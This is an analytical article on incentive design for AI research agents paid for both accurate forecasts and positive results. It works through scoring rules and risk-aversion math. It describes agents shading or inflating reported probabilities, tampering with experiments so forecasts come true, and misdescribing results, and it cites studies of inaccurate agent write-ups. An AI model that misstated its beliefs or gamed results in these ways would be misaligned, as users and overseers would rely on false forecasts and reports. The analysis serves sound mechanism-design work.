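# Paying Research Agents for Both Accurate Forecasts and Positive Results: Hedging and Honest Reporting

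## What it means to pay for a forecast and for a result

An AI research agent is a software system, usually a large language model with tools, that proposes experiments, runs them and writes up what it found. Its users want useful results, and they want to know how likely an experiment is to work before they spend money on it. A natural scheme is to make one payment for an accurate forecast and another for a positive result. But the payments interact. An agent that dislikes risk can protect itself against a failed experiment by stating a lower chance of success than it believes. This raises its forecast payment if the experiment fails, but gives users a forecast that is too low.

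### One agent, one experiment

A single agent plans a single experiment. It writes down what will count as a positive result, for example that a new training method beats the old one by at least two percentage points on a named test. It then states the probability of that result, runs the experiment and receives its payment. The payment would be money if the agent were a person. For an AI agent, it is usually the numerical reward that training pushes it to increase, and the same arithmetic applies.

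The agent's *belief*, p, is the probability it assigns to a positive result, and its *report*, q, is the probability it states. Reporting is *honest* when q equals p. The *outcome*, x, is 1 if the experiment gives the positive result defined in advance and 0 if it does not. The agent receives a *forecast score*, which depends on the report and the outcome, and a *success reward*, B, which it gets only if x is 1 and whose size does not depend on the report. A *stake* is anything apart from the forecast score that makes the agent better or worse off depending on the outcome. The success reward is a stake, and so is a publication that a human researcher gets only if the experiment works, even if nobody meant it as an incentive.

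Only the agent has access to p. Over many experiments, an outsider can check whether the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur: of the experiments rated at 70 percent, about 70 percent should come out positive. Calibration is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. An agent that sincerely believes 0.9 when 0.7 would be right is honest but badly calibrated. If it understates its belief and reports 0.7, its forecasts will be well calibrated even though they are dishonest.

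Parts of this setup already exist. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small follow-up experiments in total. Before any experiment ran, the agent registered an event for each one (a stated statistic passes a threshold) and then gave a probability that the event would occur. Adding a forecast score and a success reward would produce the procedure described above.

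Kanke's records also show that whether a result counts as positive can depend on the registered threshold. In four cases the agents tested the same idea, and three model reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the registrations required a gap of at least 5 points, and those results counted as positive. The fourth required 8 points, and its result counted as negative. A success reward would have gone to three of the four for much the same evidence. Letting the agent choose the threshold afterwards would be worse, because x would nearly always be 1. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists outcome switching and selective reporting among the habits that inflated false positives in research on human subjects, and draws parallels to experiments with AI. How strict a threshold the agent should have to register is a separate design problem, and this analysis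 takes the threshold as given.

### Why success pay needs a forecast score

If the agent receives only the success reward, its report earns nothing, so it has no reason to report carefully. If a high report helps get an experiment approved, the agent has a reason to *inflate*, meaning to state a probability above its belief. An experiment with a 20 percent chance of working brings in 0.2B on average if it runs and nothing if it does not, so the agent gains by stating whatever number gets the experiment approved.

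In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) studied a closely related problem in software teams, where a worker knows something about how long a task will take and also does the task. One simple score they consider equals twice the predicted time minus the actual time. It rewards finishing early, but it also rewards a long prediction, so the worker scores higher by withholding any information that would shorten the estimate. They prove that the worker reliably shares information only if the worker's own score also rewards accuracy.

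Some ways of scoring accuracy reward exaggeration. One example is a linear score, 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome. An agent with a belief of 0.7 averages 0.58 under this score if it reports 0.7, but 0.70 if it reports 1. A *proper scoring rule* is a forecast score whose average, computed with the agent's own belief, is highest when the report equals that belief. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, describe a broad consensus across disciplines that scores for probability forecasts should have this property.

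The standard example is the *quadratic score*, 1 − (q − x)². It is 1 minus the Brier score, a penalty used by weather forecasters, so higher is better. An agent that believes the probability of success is 0.7 and reports 0.7 receives 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure, an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 0.5 would give it 0.75 for certain, and reporting 1 would give it an average of 0.70.

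The proof that honesty always wins on average takes two lines, and Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives it in lecture slides on eliciting beliefs. The average score is 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which is zero only at q = p. Rearranging the average gives a form that is easier to use:

average score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

A misstatement in either direction lowers the agent's expected score by the square of its size, so large lies carry a heavy penalty and small ones almost none. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.6 loses one hundredth of a point in expectation.

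### Why a forecast score needs success pay

The same formula shows the weakness of paying for accuracy alone. An honest agent earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is lowest when p is 0.5 and highest when the outcome is certain. The experiment with a belief of 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, while one that the agent knows to be nearly hopeless, with a belief of 0.01, earns 0.99. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that proper scoring rules in general pay more, on average, when the outcome is more predictable. An agent paid only for its forecasts would therefore do best to propose experiments from which nobody learns anything. Kanke observes that such an agent spends a limited budget poorly even if it runs every experiment correctly.

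There is also some indirect evidence that forecasting and finding things out are separable. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that designed algorithms by following the scientific method, and made it write a numerical prediction before each change and reconcile it with the result. These required steps made the process look more coherent, but a simpler loop without them got better results. The finding is limited evidence here because Smith tested a whole procedure rather than a payment for accuracy, but it doesn't support the hope that good predictions will bring good results.

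This is the reason for the second payment. With B = 1 and an honest report, the agent's average total is 1 + p², which rises with p over its whole range. The hopeless experiment is now worth 1.00 to the agent and the promising one 1.49. A sure success is worth more than either, however, so the designer still has to define a positive result so that sure successes are rare or worth having.

### The lower report as insurance

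The success reward does not undermine the forecast score for a *risk-neutral* agent, one that cares only about the average payment. The agent gets B after a success whatever it reported, so B adds the same amount to the average payment for every report and does not change how the reports rank. Healy makes the general point that the quadratic score stays proper if the designer adds a different constant to each outcome, and a success reward is such a constant.

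A *risk-averse* agent accepts a lower average payment in exchange for less variation, as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance. Such an agent may report dishonestly even without a reward for success. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success and is paid 100 times the quadratic score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, and an analyst who dislikes risk enough will choose it. Under this payment rule, risk aversion moves reports towards 0.5, whether the agent's belief is above or below it.

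The success reward changes this. In the running example, the agent believes it will succeed with probability 0.7, the success reward is 1, and the forecast earns the quadratic score. The example compares the honest report of 0.7 with a report of 0.47, which is about the best choice for a moderately risk-averse agent under one standard model.

| Report | Total after success (chance 0.7) | Total after failure (chance 0.3) | Difference | Average total |
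|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 0.91 + 1 = 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| 0.47 | 0.72 + 1 = 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.44 |

An agent can insure itself against failure by *shading*, which means reporting a probability below its belief. It gives up 0.19 after a success, when it has just collected the success reward and can spare the loss, and gains 0.27 after a failure, when it has nothing else. On average, this insurance costs the agent about 0.05.

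A lower report protects the agent because, at an honest report of 0.7, the forecast score and the success reward are both bets on success. The forecast score is the smaller bet, paying 0.40 more if the experiment works than if it fails. Lowering the report shrinks that difference, which reaches zero at 0.5. Below 0.5, the forecast score pays more after a failure than after a success (0.78 against 0.72 in the table), so it starts to offset the success reward. Risk aversion about the forecast score alone would never push the report below 0.5.

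The first units of this insurance are also cheap. Moving the report from 0.70 to 0.69 lowers the payment by 0.006 after a success and raises it by 0.014 after a failure, and the average payment falls by only 0.0001. Under a proper score, insurance near the honest report is priced at almost fair odds, so even a mildly risk-averse agent will want some. The price rises as the report moves further from the honest one.

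Someone who reads 0.47 will think the experiment is more likely to fail than succeed, when the agent believes the opposite. The example assumes that the experiment runs whatever the forecast is. If a manager cancelled projects with low forecasts, the agent could lose its chance at the success reward by shading its forecast down, which would change its incentives.

### Two meanings of hedging

Economists call this behaviour hedging. In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues describe it as a worry about laboratory studies that pay people both for accurate beliefs and for other decisions. Risk-averse participants can use the beliefs they state to insure against those decisions turning out badly.

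Meteorologists have used "hedging" more broadly. Wilson and Ebert, two weather researchers, compare the dictionary sense (reducing the risk of a bet by betting on the other side) with Allan Murphy's 1970s definition, under which a forecaster hedges whenever forecast and judgment differ. In their example, a forecaster believes in a 50 percent chance but issues 20 percent in the hope of a better score. Issuing 80 percent would also be hedging under this definition. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use the word this way when they explain that a proper score is one under which the forecaster cannot benefit, on average, from hedging. Jolliffe gives this behaviour a good name in the title of a conference talk, *Playing the score*.

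The difference matters because a proper score removes a risk-neutral forecaster's incentive to misreport for a higher expected score, but it doesn't stop a risk-averse one from misreporting to insure its income. From here on, *hedging* has only the economists' sense of choosing a report that pays more in the outcome where the agent's other income is low. An agent rewarded for success hedges by understating the probability of success (shading), while one whose other income came from failures, such as a sceptic with a reputation for debunking, would hedge by overstating it (inflating). Economists' usage varies a little. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) treat a financial stake in the event as a separate case and use "hedge" only when the agent can take a further action to offset its prediction.

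### Misstated forecasts, altered experiments and misdescribed results

An agent paid for both a forecast and a result can cheat by misstating the forecast, but also by tampering with the experiment so that the forecast comes true. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a company's internal betting market on whether a product will ship may reward sabotage. Bacon and colleagues found a milder version, in which a manager and a worker can both gain if the manager predicts a late finish and the worker slows down to match it. Under the quadratic score alone, an agent that has reported 0.3 receives 0.91 if the experiment fails and 0.51 if it succeeds, so it would gain by making the experiment fail. The success reward in the running example happens to remove this incentive, because with B = 1, success pays 2q more than failure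 after any report q. With a smaller reward, an agent that had reported a low enough q would still gain from failure.

The agent could also misreport the result without tampering with the experiment. AI agents do produce inaccurate write-ups. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check. That count depends on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many in a sample of 30. When they traced individual numbers by hand, about four in five of the unsupported ones did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Carelessness explains that pattern at least as well as an attempt to gain credit does. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,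 saw agents start with marketable claims and drop them in favor of negative results, although 7 of the 11 people they asked had expected the agent to cherry-pick or to try analyses until one looked significant. Neither study isolates the effect of rewarding success.

Altered experiments and misdescribed results leave traces that a designer can look for. In Kanke's study, a separate system implemented each experiment without seeing the forecast, a fresh machine reran the evaluation, and three model auditors inspected the files. These precautions don't protect against a forecast shaded away from what the agent believes, because the files don't record that belief.

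## Theory: how a success reward lowers the forecast of a risk-averse agent

A short proof confirms that a success reward leaves a risk-neutral agent honest. Write S₁(q) for the forecast score after a success and S₀(q) for the score after a failure. Under the quadratic score, S₁(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and S₀(q) = 1 − q². With the success reward added, the agent's average total payment is

p[B + S₁(q)] + (1 − p)S₀(q) = pB + [pS₁(q) + (1 − p)S₀(q)]

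The expected reward pB does not depend on the report q, so under a proper score a risk-neutral agent's best report is still p. This is true for any size of B, and even if B is negative, which makes it a penalty for success.

The proof requires a unit of payment to be worth as much to the agent after a success as after a failure. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives an example where this fails. A man paralysed by a nerve disease may recover within a year. His wife is risk-neutral, but money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the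 same indifference implies a chance of about 82 percent.

Risk aversion can create a similar imbalance out of payments alone, because the success reward leaves the agent with less use for another unit.

### The hedging formula

The standard model of risk aversion gives the agent a utility function u, which assigns a value u(z) to each total payment z, and assumes that the agent maximizes the average of u. Utility always rises with payment. For a risk-averse agent it rises more and more slowly, so its slope u′(z), the value of one more small unit, falls as z grows. The agent picks q to maximize

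p u(B + S₁(q)) + (1 − p) u(S₀(q))

Under the quadratic score, raising the report by a small amount d adds 2(1 − q)d to the payment after a success and takes 2qd from the payment after a failure. At the best report, the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

p × 2(1 − q) × u′(B + S₁(q)) = (1 − p) × 2q × u′(S₀(q))

Rearranging gives the hedging formula:

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(B + S₁(q)) / u′(S₀(q))]

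The left side is the odds of success the agent states, and p/(1 − p) is the odds it believes. The remaining factor is the value of an extra unit after a success divided by its value after a failure. For a risk-neutral agent this ratio is 1, so the agent reports honestly. A risk-averse agent that ends up richer after a success has a ratio below 1, so it states lower odds than it believes. The success reward affects the report only through this ratio.

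Because q appears on both sides, the formula must be solved for q. Armantier and Treich show that a risk-averse agent has exactly one best report.

The formula also holds for proper scores other than the quadratic. Armantier and Treich use the known result that any proper score for a yes-or-no event can be built from a convex function g, where g(p) is the average score of an honest agent with belief p. For the quadratic score, g(p) is 1 − p(1 − p). As the report q rises, the payment after a success grows at the rate (1 − q)g″(q), and the payment after a failure shrinks at the rate q g″(q). The common factor g″(q) cancels from the balance above, which leaves the same formula. Using a different proper score therefore changes how much the agent hedges but doesn't remove the reason for hedging.

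Economists call a belief reweighted by the value of money in each outcome a risk-neutral probability. According to *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013), all the standard methods of eliciting beliefs with money essentially reveal this probability and not the belief. A hedged report still gives the odds at which the agent would exchange a small payment after a success for one after a failure. Those odds are useful to a user who wants to know whether the experiment will work only if they happen to match the agent's belief.

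### Worked numbers

Liu and Saona use exponential utility, u(z) = −e^(−az), where a larger coefficient a means more risk aversion. An agent with a = 1 values a coin flip that pays 0 or 1 about as much as a certain payment of 0.38. With this utility, adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices, so the designer doesn't need to know how much the agent already has, as long as that amount doesn't depend on the result.

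The slope of this utility function is ae^(−az). The ratio in the hedging formula is therefore e raised to minus a times the difference between the two total payments, and under the quadratic score that difference is B + 2q − 1. Taking logarithms, and writing logit x for the log odds ln[x/(1 − x)], gives

logit q = logit p − a(B + 2q − 1)

The agent in the running example has a belief of 0.7 and a = 1. Without a success reward, it reports about 0.64 because the forecast score alone exposes it to some risk. With B = 1, it reports about 0.47. At that report, the agent receives 0.95 more after a success than after a failure, so an extra unit after a success is worth only e^(−0.95), or 39 percent, as much to it as an extra unit after a failure. Multiplying the believed odds of 2.33 by this factor gives stated odds of 0.90, or a probability of 0.47.

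The agent prefers this hedge even though it lowers the average payment from 1.49 to 1.44. It values the gamble from an honest forecast as much as a certain payment of 1.26, and the gamble from the hedged forecast as much as a certain payment of 1.34.

An agent with a belief of 0.3 responds differently, because the success reward turns its overstatement into an understatement. Without the reward, it reports 0.36 to insure against success, since an honest report would pay 0.51 after a success and 0.91 after a failure. Adding B = 1 raises the payment after a success to 1.51, so the agent insures against failure instead and lowers its report to 0.22. Misreporting reduces its average earnings by less than 0.01, which a manager watching those earnings would struggle to notice.

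A risk-seeking agent, which accepts a lower average payment for the chance of a large one, raises its report instead. An extra unit of payment adds more to its utility when the payment is already large, so it reports a higher probability to increase its payment after a success. The formula covers this case with a negative a.

| Agent | Belief 0.7, no reward | Belief 0.7, B = 1 | Belief 0.3, no reward | Belief 0.3, B = 1 |
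|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (a = 1) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Risk-neutral (a = 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Risk-seeking (a = −1) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

With the success reward, the risk-seeking agent calls an experiment likely to work when it believes the chance is 30 percent. A designer can't tell whether a success reward raises or lowers an agent's forecasts without knowing the agent's attitude to risk. Whether trained language models have a stable attitude to risk is an empirical question.

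The value of a also means nothing without a scale of payment. Liu and Saona point out that changing the monetary unit changes the coefficient in proportion while the agent's preferences stay as they were. If the designer multiplies both payments by ten, the agent with a = 1 behaves as though a were 10, and its belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.14. If the designer divides both by ten, it reports 0.67. For small a, the shading is approximately

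p − q ≈ a × p(1 − p) × (B + 2p − 1)

The distortion is thus the product of the agent's risk aversion, the uncertainty of the experiment's result and the amount the agent gains from success. It is small when the agent can nearly predict the result.

This sensitivity to scale follows from exponential utility, not from risk aversion in general. Armantier and Treich study the effect of multiplying a forecast score by a constant when there is no success reward. The effect depends on relative risk aversion, which measures an agent's dislike of risks that are a fixed proportion of its income. If relative risk aversion rises with income, as it does under exponential utility, larger payments push reports further towards 0.5. If it falls, larger payments make reports more honest, and if it stays constant, the scale makes no difference.

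### Larger rewards and lower reports

Armantier and Treich prove that, for any proper score and any risk-averse agent, a larger success reward (which they call a stake) lowers the report at every belief strictly between 0 and 1. In the hedging formula, a larger B reduces the value of an extra unit after a success but doesn't change its value after a failure, so the stated odds must fall. In their laboratory experiment, larger stakes also lowered people's reports, but by less than the theory predicts.

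They also locate the belief at which the agent reports honestly. Consider an agent about to give an honest report. If it would be richer after a success, it gains by shading a little, and if it would be richer after a failure, it gains by inflating a little. It stays honest only if the total payments are equal. Under the quadratic score this requires B + 2p − 1 = 0, or

p = (1 − B)/2

The agent shades its forecast when its belief is above this point and inflates it when its belief is below. The crossing is at 0.5 with no success reward and at 0.25 with B = 0.5. It reaches zero at B = 1, so at that reward or higher a risk-averse agent shades at every belief short of certainty. The degree of risk aversion doesn't change where the crossing is, but it determines how far reports move towards it. An extremely risk-averse agent would report close to (1 − B)/2 at almost any belief, because that report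 gives it nearly the same income whatever happens. If B is 1 or more, such an agent reports close to zero.

The crossing matters to anyone choosing the size of the success reward, because B = 1 only makes a positive result worth as much as a perfect forecast. A designer who cares more about results than about forecasts will set B higher, and a risk-averse agent will then understate every probability.

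A small success reward can nevertheless improve some forecasts. Armantier and Treich find that for beliefs up to 0.25, the agent in their example misreports less with a stake of 0.5 than with no stake. Similarly, the exponential agent with a = 1 and a belief of 0.2 reports 0.28 without a success reward, because the forecast score alone pulls its report towards 0.5. A reward of 0.5 pulls the report back down to 0.21. But at a belief of 0.7, the same reward worsens the report, moving it from 0.64 to 0.56. For a given B, the two pulls cancel exactly at only one belief, so no single value of B corrects the forecasts for a whole portfolio of experiments.

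Hedging preserves the order of one agent's forecasts. Armantier and Treich prove that the report rises strictly with the agent's belief in success, from 0 when the agent is certain of failure to 1 when it is certain of success. A manager who only wants to fund an agent's most promising experiments can therefore use hedged reports, provided that every experiment carries the same success reward and the agent's attitude to risk stays the same.

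That condition is easy to violate. Suppose a laboratory pays a success reward of B = 1 for its most important experiment and nothing for a routine one. An agent with a = 1 believes the important experiment has a 0.7 chance of working but reports 0.47. It believes the routine experiment has a 0.6 chance and reports 0.57. The manager then wrongly ranks the routine experiment as more likely to work, because the laboratory rewarded success only on the important one. Comparing reports from two agents that differ in risk aversion causes the same problem.

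### An agent that can also bet on the result

So far the agent has had to take the success reward as given. Armantier and Treich also consider an agent that can choose its own stake by betting on the event. The agent has an endowment and may bet any part of it on the event. Each unit bet earns a profit of k if the event occurs and is lost if it does not.

The agent then has two ways to move income between the outcomes. By lowering its report slightly, it gives up 1 − q after a success for every q that it gains after a failure. By betting less, it gives up k after a success for every 1 that it keeps after a failure. If these rates differ, the agent can profit by trading more through the cheaper channel, so it adjusts its report until they match:

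(1 − q)/q = k, which gives q = 1/(1 + k)

As long as the agent bets some but not all of its endowment, its report depends only on the terms of the bet, not on what the agent believes.

Suppose the agent has a = 1, an endowment of 0.5, a double-or-nothing bet (k = 1) and no other success reward. It then reports exactly 0.5 for every belief between 0.5 and 0.73. It bets about 0.20 if it believes 0.6 and about 0.42 if it believes 0.7, so only the size of the bet distinguishes these beliefs. Above 0.73 the agent bets its whole endowment, the bet acts as a fixed stake of 1, and the report begins to rise again.

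The forecast payment can also distort the bet. With k = 3, a bet on success breaks even at a probability of 0.25, but the agent with a = 1 starts betting at a belief of about 0.17, when it expects to lose money on the bet. Its low report pays well after a failure and badly after a success, so it bets on success to reduce the difference. A research agent would be in a similar position if it could commit part of its own budget to follow-up work that pays off only when the first experiment succeeds. Paying it for accurate forecasts could then lead it to start follow-up work that it would otherwise reject.

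### Fixed beliefs and a fixed experiment

These results take p as given. Armantier and Treich explicitly assume that the agent can neither learn more about the event nor influence it. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, similarly treats the outcome as independent of the report. This assumption is natural for dice or the weather, but it is a strong one for an agent that runs the experiment it has forecast. It fits much better if a separate system does the work without seeing the forecast, as in Kanke's study.

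When the agent can influence the result, hedging weakens its motive to spend effort on making the experiment succeed. In the running example, hedging cuts the agent's gain from success over failure from 1.40 to about 0.95. Effort also changes p, so the agent has to choose its report and its effort together, and the hedging formula, which treats p as fixed, no longer gives the best choice.

The agent must also have a single probability in mind. In an appendix, Armantier and Treich allow it to be unsure which of several probabilities is right and to dislike not knowing, a trait economists call ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion adds to the effect of risk aversion, with or without a stake. It can even distort the report of an agent neutral towards ordinary risk, so the proof for risk-neutral agents does not cover an ambiguity-averse one. The problem is likely to arise in forecasts of new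 experiments, because an agent often has little basis for settling on one number.

### Small forecast payments and the no-stake condition

In their 1988 article *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler set out a condition that a success reward violates. A forecaster meets this *no-stake condition* if its wealth, apart from the payment for the forecast, is the same whether or not the event occurs.

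The article compares scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability, promissory notes and lotteries. With promissory notes, the expert names a price for a note that pays out if the event occurs. With lotteries, the expert compares a ticket that pays a prize if the event occurs with one that pays the same prize with a stated chance. The elicited probability is the stated chance at which the expert is indifferent between the two tickets. If utility is linear in money, all three methods recover the expert's belief. If utility is curved and the expert has no stake, lotteries still recover it, but scoring rules and promissory notes do so only in the limit as the payments shrink to zero. If the expert has both curved utility and a stake, any of the three can give the wrong probability.

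Making the forecast payment tiny does not by itself avoid the problem. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that small payments make the curvature of utility irrelevant in practice, which he called the hypothesis of rigidity. But Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event.

In the running example, shrinking the forecast score does not make the agent report its true belief. If the success reward stays at 1 and the forecast score shrinks towards zero, the agent ends up with roughly 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, whatever it reports. An extra unit after a success is then worth e^(−1), or 37 percent, of a unit after a failure. An agent with a belief of 0.7 therefore reports 0.46, slightly lower than the 0.47 it reported when the forecast score was at full size. The forecast payment is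 too small to insure the agent to any useful extent, but the agent still shifts its report to collect more of the payment after a failure, when it values the money more. The lottery method also gives 0.46 for this agent, because the prize is worth less to it when added to the success reward. To bring the report close to the belief, the designer has to make the success reward small, which weakens the incentive to find positive results.

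### Stakes the designer cannot observe

If the designer knows both B and the agent's utility function, they can in principle recover the agent's belief from the report. With exponential utility, logit p = logit q + a(B + 2q − 1), so a report q of 0.47 corresponds to a belief p of about 0.7. The designer can't make this correction if the agent's stakes are hidden. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995, as Armantier and Treich summarize it, that if the experimenter can't observe the agent's stakes, no method based on the rates at which the agent trades payment in one outcome for payment in the other can elicit beliefs without bias. This holds even if the experimenter knows the utility function and can run several experiments.

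Exponential utility gives a compact illustration. Adding B to the agent's income after a success multiplies its utility there by e^(−aB). Belief and stake therefore affect the agent's choices only through the product

[p/(1 − p)] × e^(−aB)

An agent with a = 1, a belief of 0.7 and a hidden success reward of 1 has a product of 0.86, and so does an agent with a = 1, a belief of 0.46 and no reward. The two will make the same choices from any menu of bets, lotteries or scores, so collecting more choices doesn't help tell them apart. If the designer knows that a = 1 but nothing about the stake, a report of 0.47 could come from a belief of 0.46 with no stake, 0.70 with a stake of 1, 0.86 with a stake of 2, or 0.24 with a loss of 1 when the experiment succeeds.

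Tsakas gives a short proof of a closely related result, which covers anything that makes money worth more in one outcome than in another. For any belief that gives both outcomes some chance, an observer can construct utilities that explain all of the agent's choices among bets. This is possible because expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by the utility of the payment in that outcome, so doubling the probability and halving every utility leaves the product unchanged. Tsakas also stresses in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) that standard elicitation assumes the agent has no stake in the outcome and cannot test this assumption with the choices it collects.

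Economists have found ways around the impossibility by assuming more or collecting other data. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, offer two procedures. One assumes that the agent's utility is bounded, and the other infers the hidden endowment from the agent's choices before eliciting the belief. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, also covers agents that care about the outcome itself. Tsakas objects that procedures based on bounded utility approach the true belief only as payments become enormous, and that inferring hidden payments takes a lot of data and misses stakes that are not payments. Neither of Jaffray and Karni's procedures could distinguish the two exponential agents above, because the two make the same choices between monetary gambles. Tsakas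 (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, adds a question that reveals whether a report is too high or too low, but not by how much.

The designer of an AI research agent has an advantage over an experimenter with human participants, because the designer sets B. But the impossibility result still applies to anything else the agent gains from success. A model whose earlier training rewarded working code and positive findings might still value them even if the current payment scheme doesn't reward them. Its forecasts would then reflect a stake outside the scheme, and correcting them for the stated B would leave some of the error.

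## Theory: reward combinations that distort forecasts even without risk aversion

A risk-neutral agent reports honestly if its payment is a proper forecast score plus a success reward that doesn't depend on the report. Many schemes that sound reasonable break this condition, and even a risk-neutral agent will then misreport. Some transform the total before paying it out, some multiply the score and the reward instead of adding them, and some let the report earn the agent something besides its score.

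The examples below again use the belief of 0.7 and the quadratic score. The results for pass marks, products and surprise bonuses are derived here from the definitions, not from a published source. The results for unequal weights, funding decisions and contests build on the works named with them.

### Pass marks

Suppose a laboratory adds the two payments together but keeps using the agent only if the total reaches 0.9. The agent then cares only about whether the total reaches 0.9, so it maximizes its chance of passing. With B = 1, the total after a success is 2 − (1 − q)², which is never below 1, so the agent always passes. The total after a failure is 1 − q², which reaches 0.9 only if q is at most √0.1, or about 0.316. The agent is therefore certain to pass if it reports 0.316 or less. If it honestly reports 0.7, its total after a failure is only 0.51, so it passes only 70 percent of the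 time.

The pass mark is more harmful than hedging, which preserves the ranking of an agent's experiments. Under the pass mark, agents with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.95 are both content with any report between 0 and 0.316.

A higher bar reverses the error, so the agent overstates its forecast. If the total must reach 1.95, the agent can never reach it after a failure, and reaches it after a success only if it reported at least 0.776. An honest report of 0.7 earns only 1.91 after a success, so the agent raises its report to at least 0.776. An agent with a belief of 0.2 would inflate to the same level, since it has no other way to reach the bar.

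Even without a success reward (B = 0), a pass mark on accuracy still punishes honest uncertainty. If the bar is 0.9, an agent that honestly reports 0.6 scores 0.84 after a success and 0.64 after a failure, so it never passes. It does better to report at least 0.684 and pass whenever the experiment works.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

In a contest, the score a forecaster must beat depends on the other contestants. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for a single prize, which goes to the one with the better quadratic score. The first believes an event has a 0.8 chance of occurring, and the second believes the chance is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not occur, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports a number above 0.9, she wins whenever the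 event occurs, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance.

The same reasoning applies when an agent believes the probability of success is 0.7 and its rival reports 0.8. The agent expects an honest report to win 30 percent of the time and any report above 0.8 to win 70 percent of the time. If the rival reports 0.6, an honest report already wins whenever the experiment succeeds, so the agent gains nothing by lying. When many rivals report numbers near 1, the agent may do best to report a low number, because it would be the only one to have predicted a failure. Whether the agent reports too high or too low therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to report.

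Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner by a deterministic rule, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best choice. A deterministic rule can produce only finitely many patterns of winners, while a forecaster can hold infinitely many beliefs, so some different reports must do equally well. They propose a lottery instead, in which a better relative score raises a forecaster's chance of winning the prize.

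People do exploit such contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. He told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster, one that knew the true distribution behind each question, and 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when it was honest, 16.2 percent when it distorted its forecast on one question and 17.3 percent when it distorted two. The benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared when the tournament had about ten questions. A laboratory that tries several research agents on a handful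 of experiments and keeps the best forecaster is running the kind of short contest in which an agent can improve its chances by distorting its forecasts.

### Multiplying success by accuracy

A designer may feel that an agent deserves no credit for a success it failed to foresee, and so multiply the two payments. The agent then receives the forecast score if the experiment succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its average payment is

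p × [1 − (1 − q)²]

The expected payment rises with the reported probability q until q reaches 1. An agent with a belief of 0.7 earns 0.637 on average by reporting honestly and 0.70 by reporting 1. The belief p scales the expected payment but doesn't change which report maximizes it, so even an agent that gives the experiment a 1 percent chance of success reports 1. The agent loses nothing by wrongly forecasting success, because the payment after a failure is zero whatever it reported.

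A milder version pays the forecast score whatever the result and doubles it after a success. This still distorts the report, and a more general rule gives the size of the distortion.

### Scoring one outcome more often or sooner

Let the forecast score count with weight w₁ after a success and w₀ after a failure. The balance behind the hedging formula still applies, with the ratio of weights in place of the ratio of utility slopes:

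q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × (w₁/w₀)

If failed experiments are scored half as often as successful ones, perhaps because agents abandon half of them before the final evaluation, the ratio is 2. Believed odds of 2.33 then become stated odds of 4.67, which is a reported probability of 0.82. Doubling the score after a success has the same effect. The product is the limiting case in which failures have no weight.

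The problem is known in weather and economic forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only when an extreme event occurred encourages forecasters to overemphasize such events, and it cites a proof that a proper score stops being proper when multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome. Such weights can also be introduced unintentionally. Witkowski and colleagues point out that sharing out a prize by dividing each contestant's score by the sum of all the scores distorts reports, because the sum differs between outcomes. Normalizing rewards when training language models raises a related problem.

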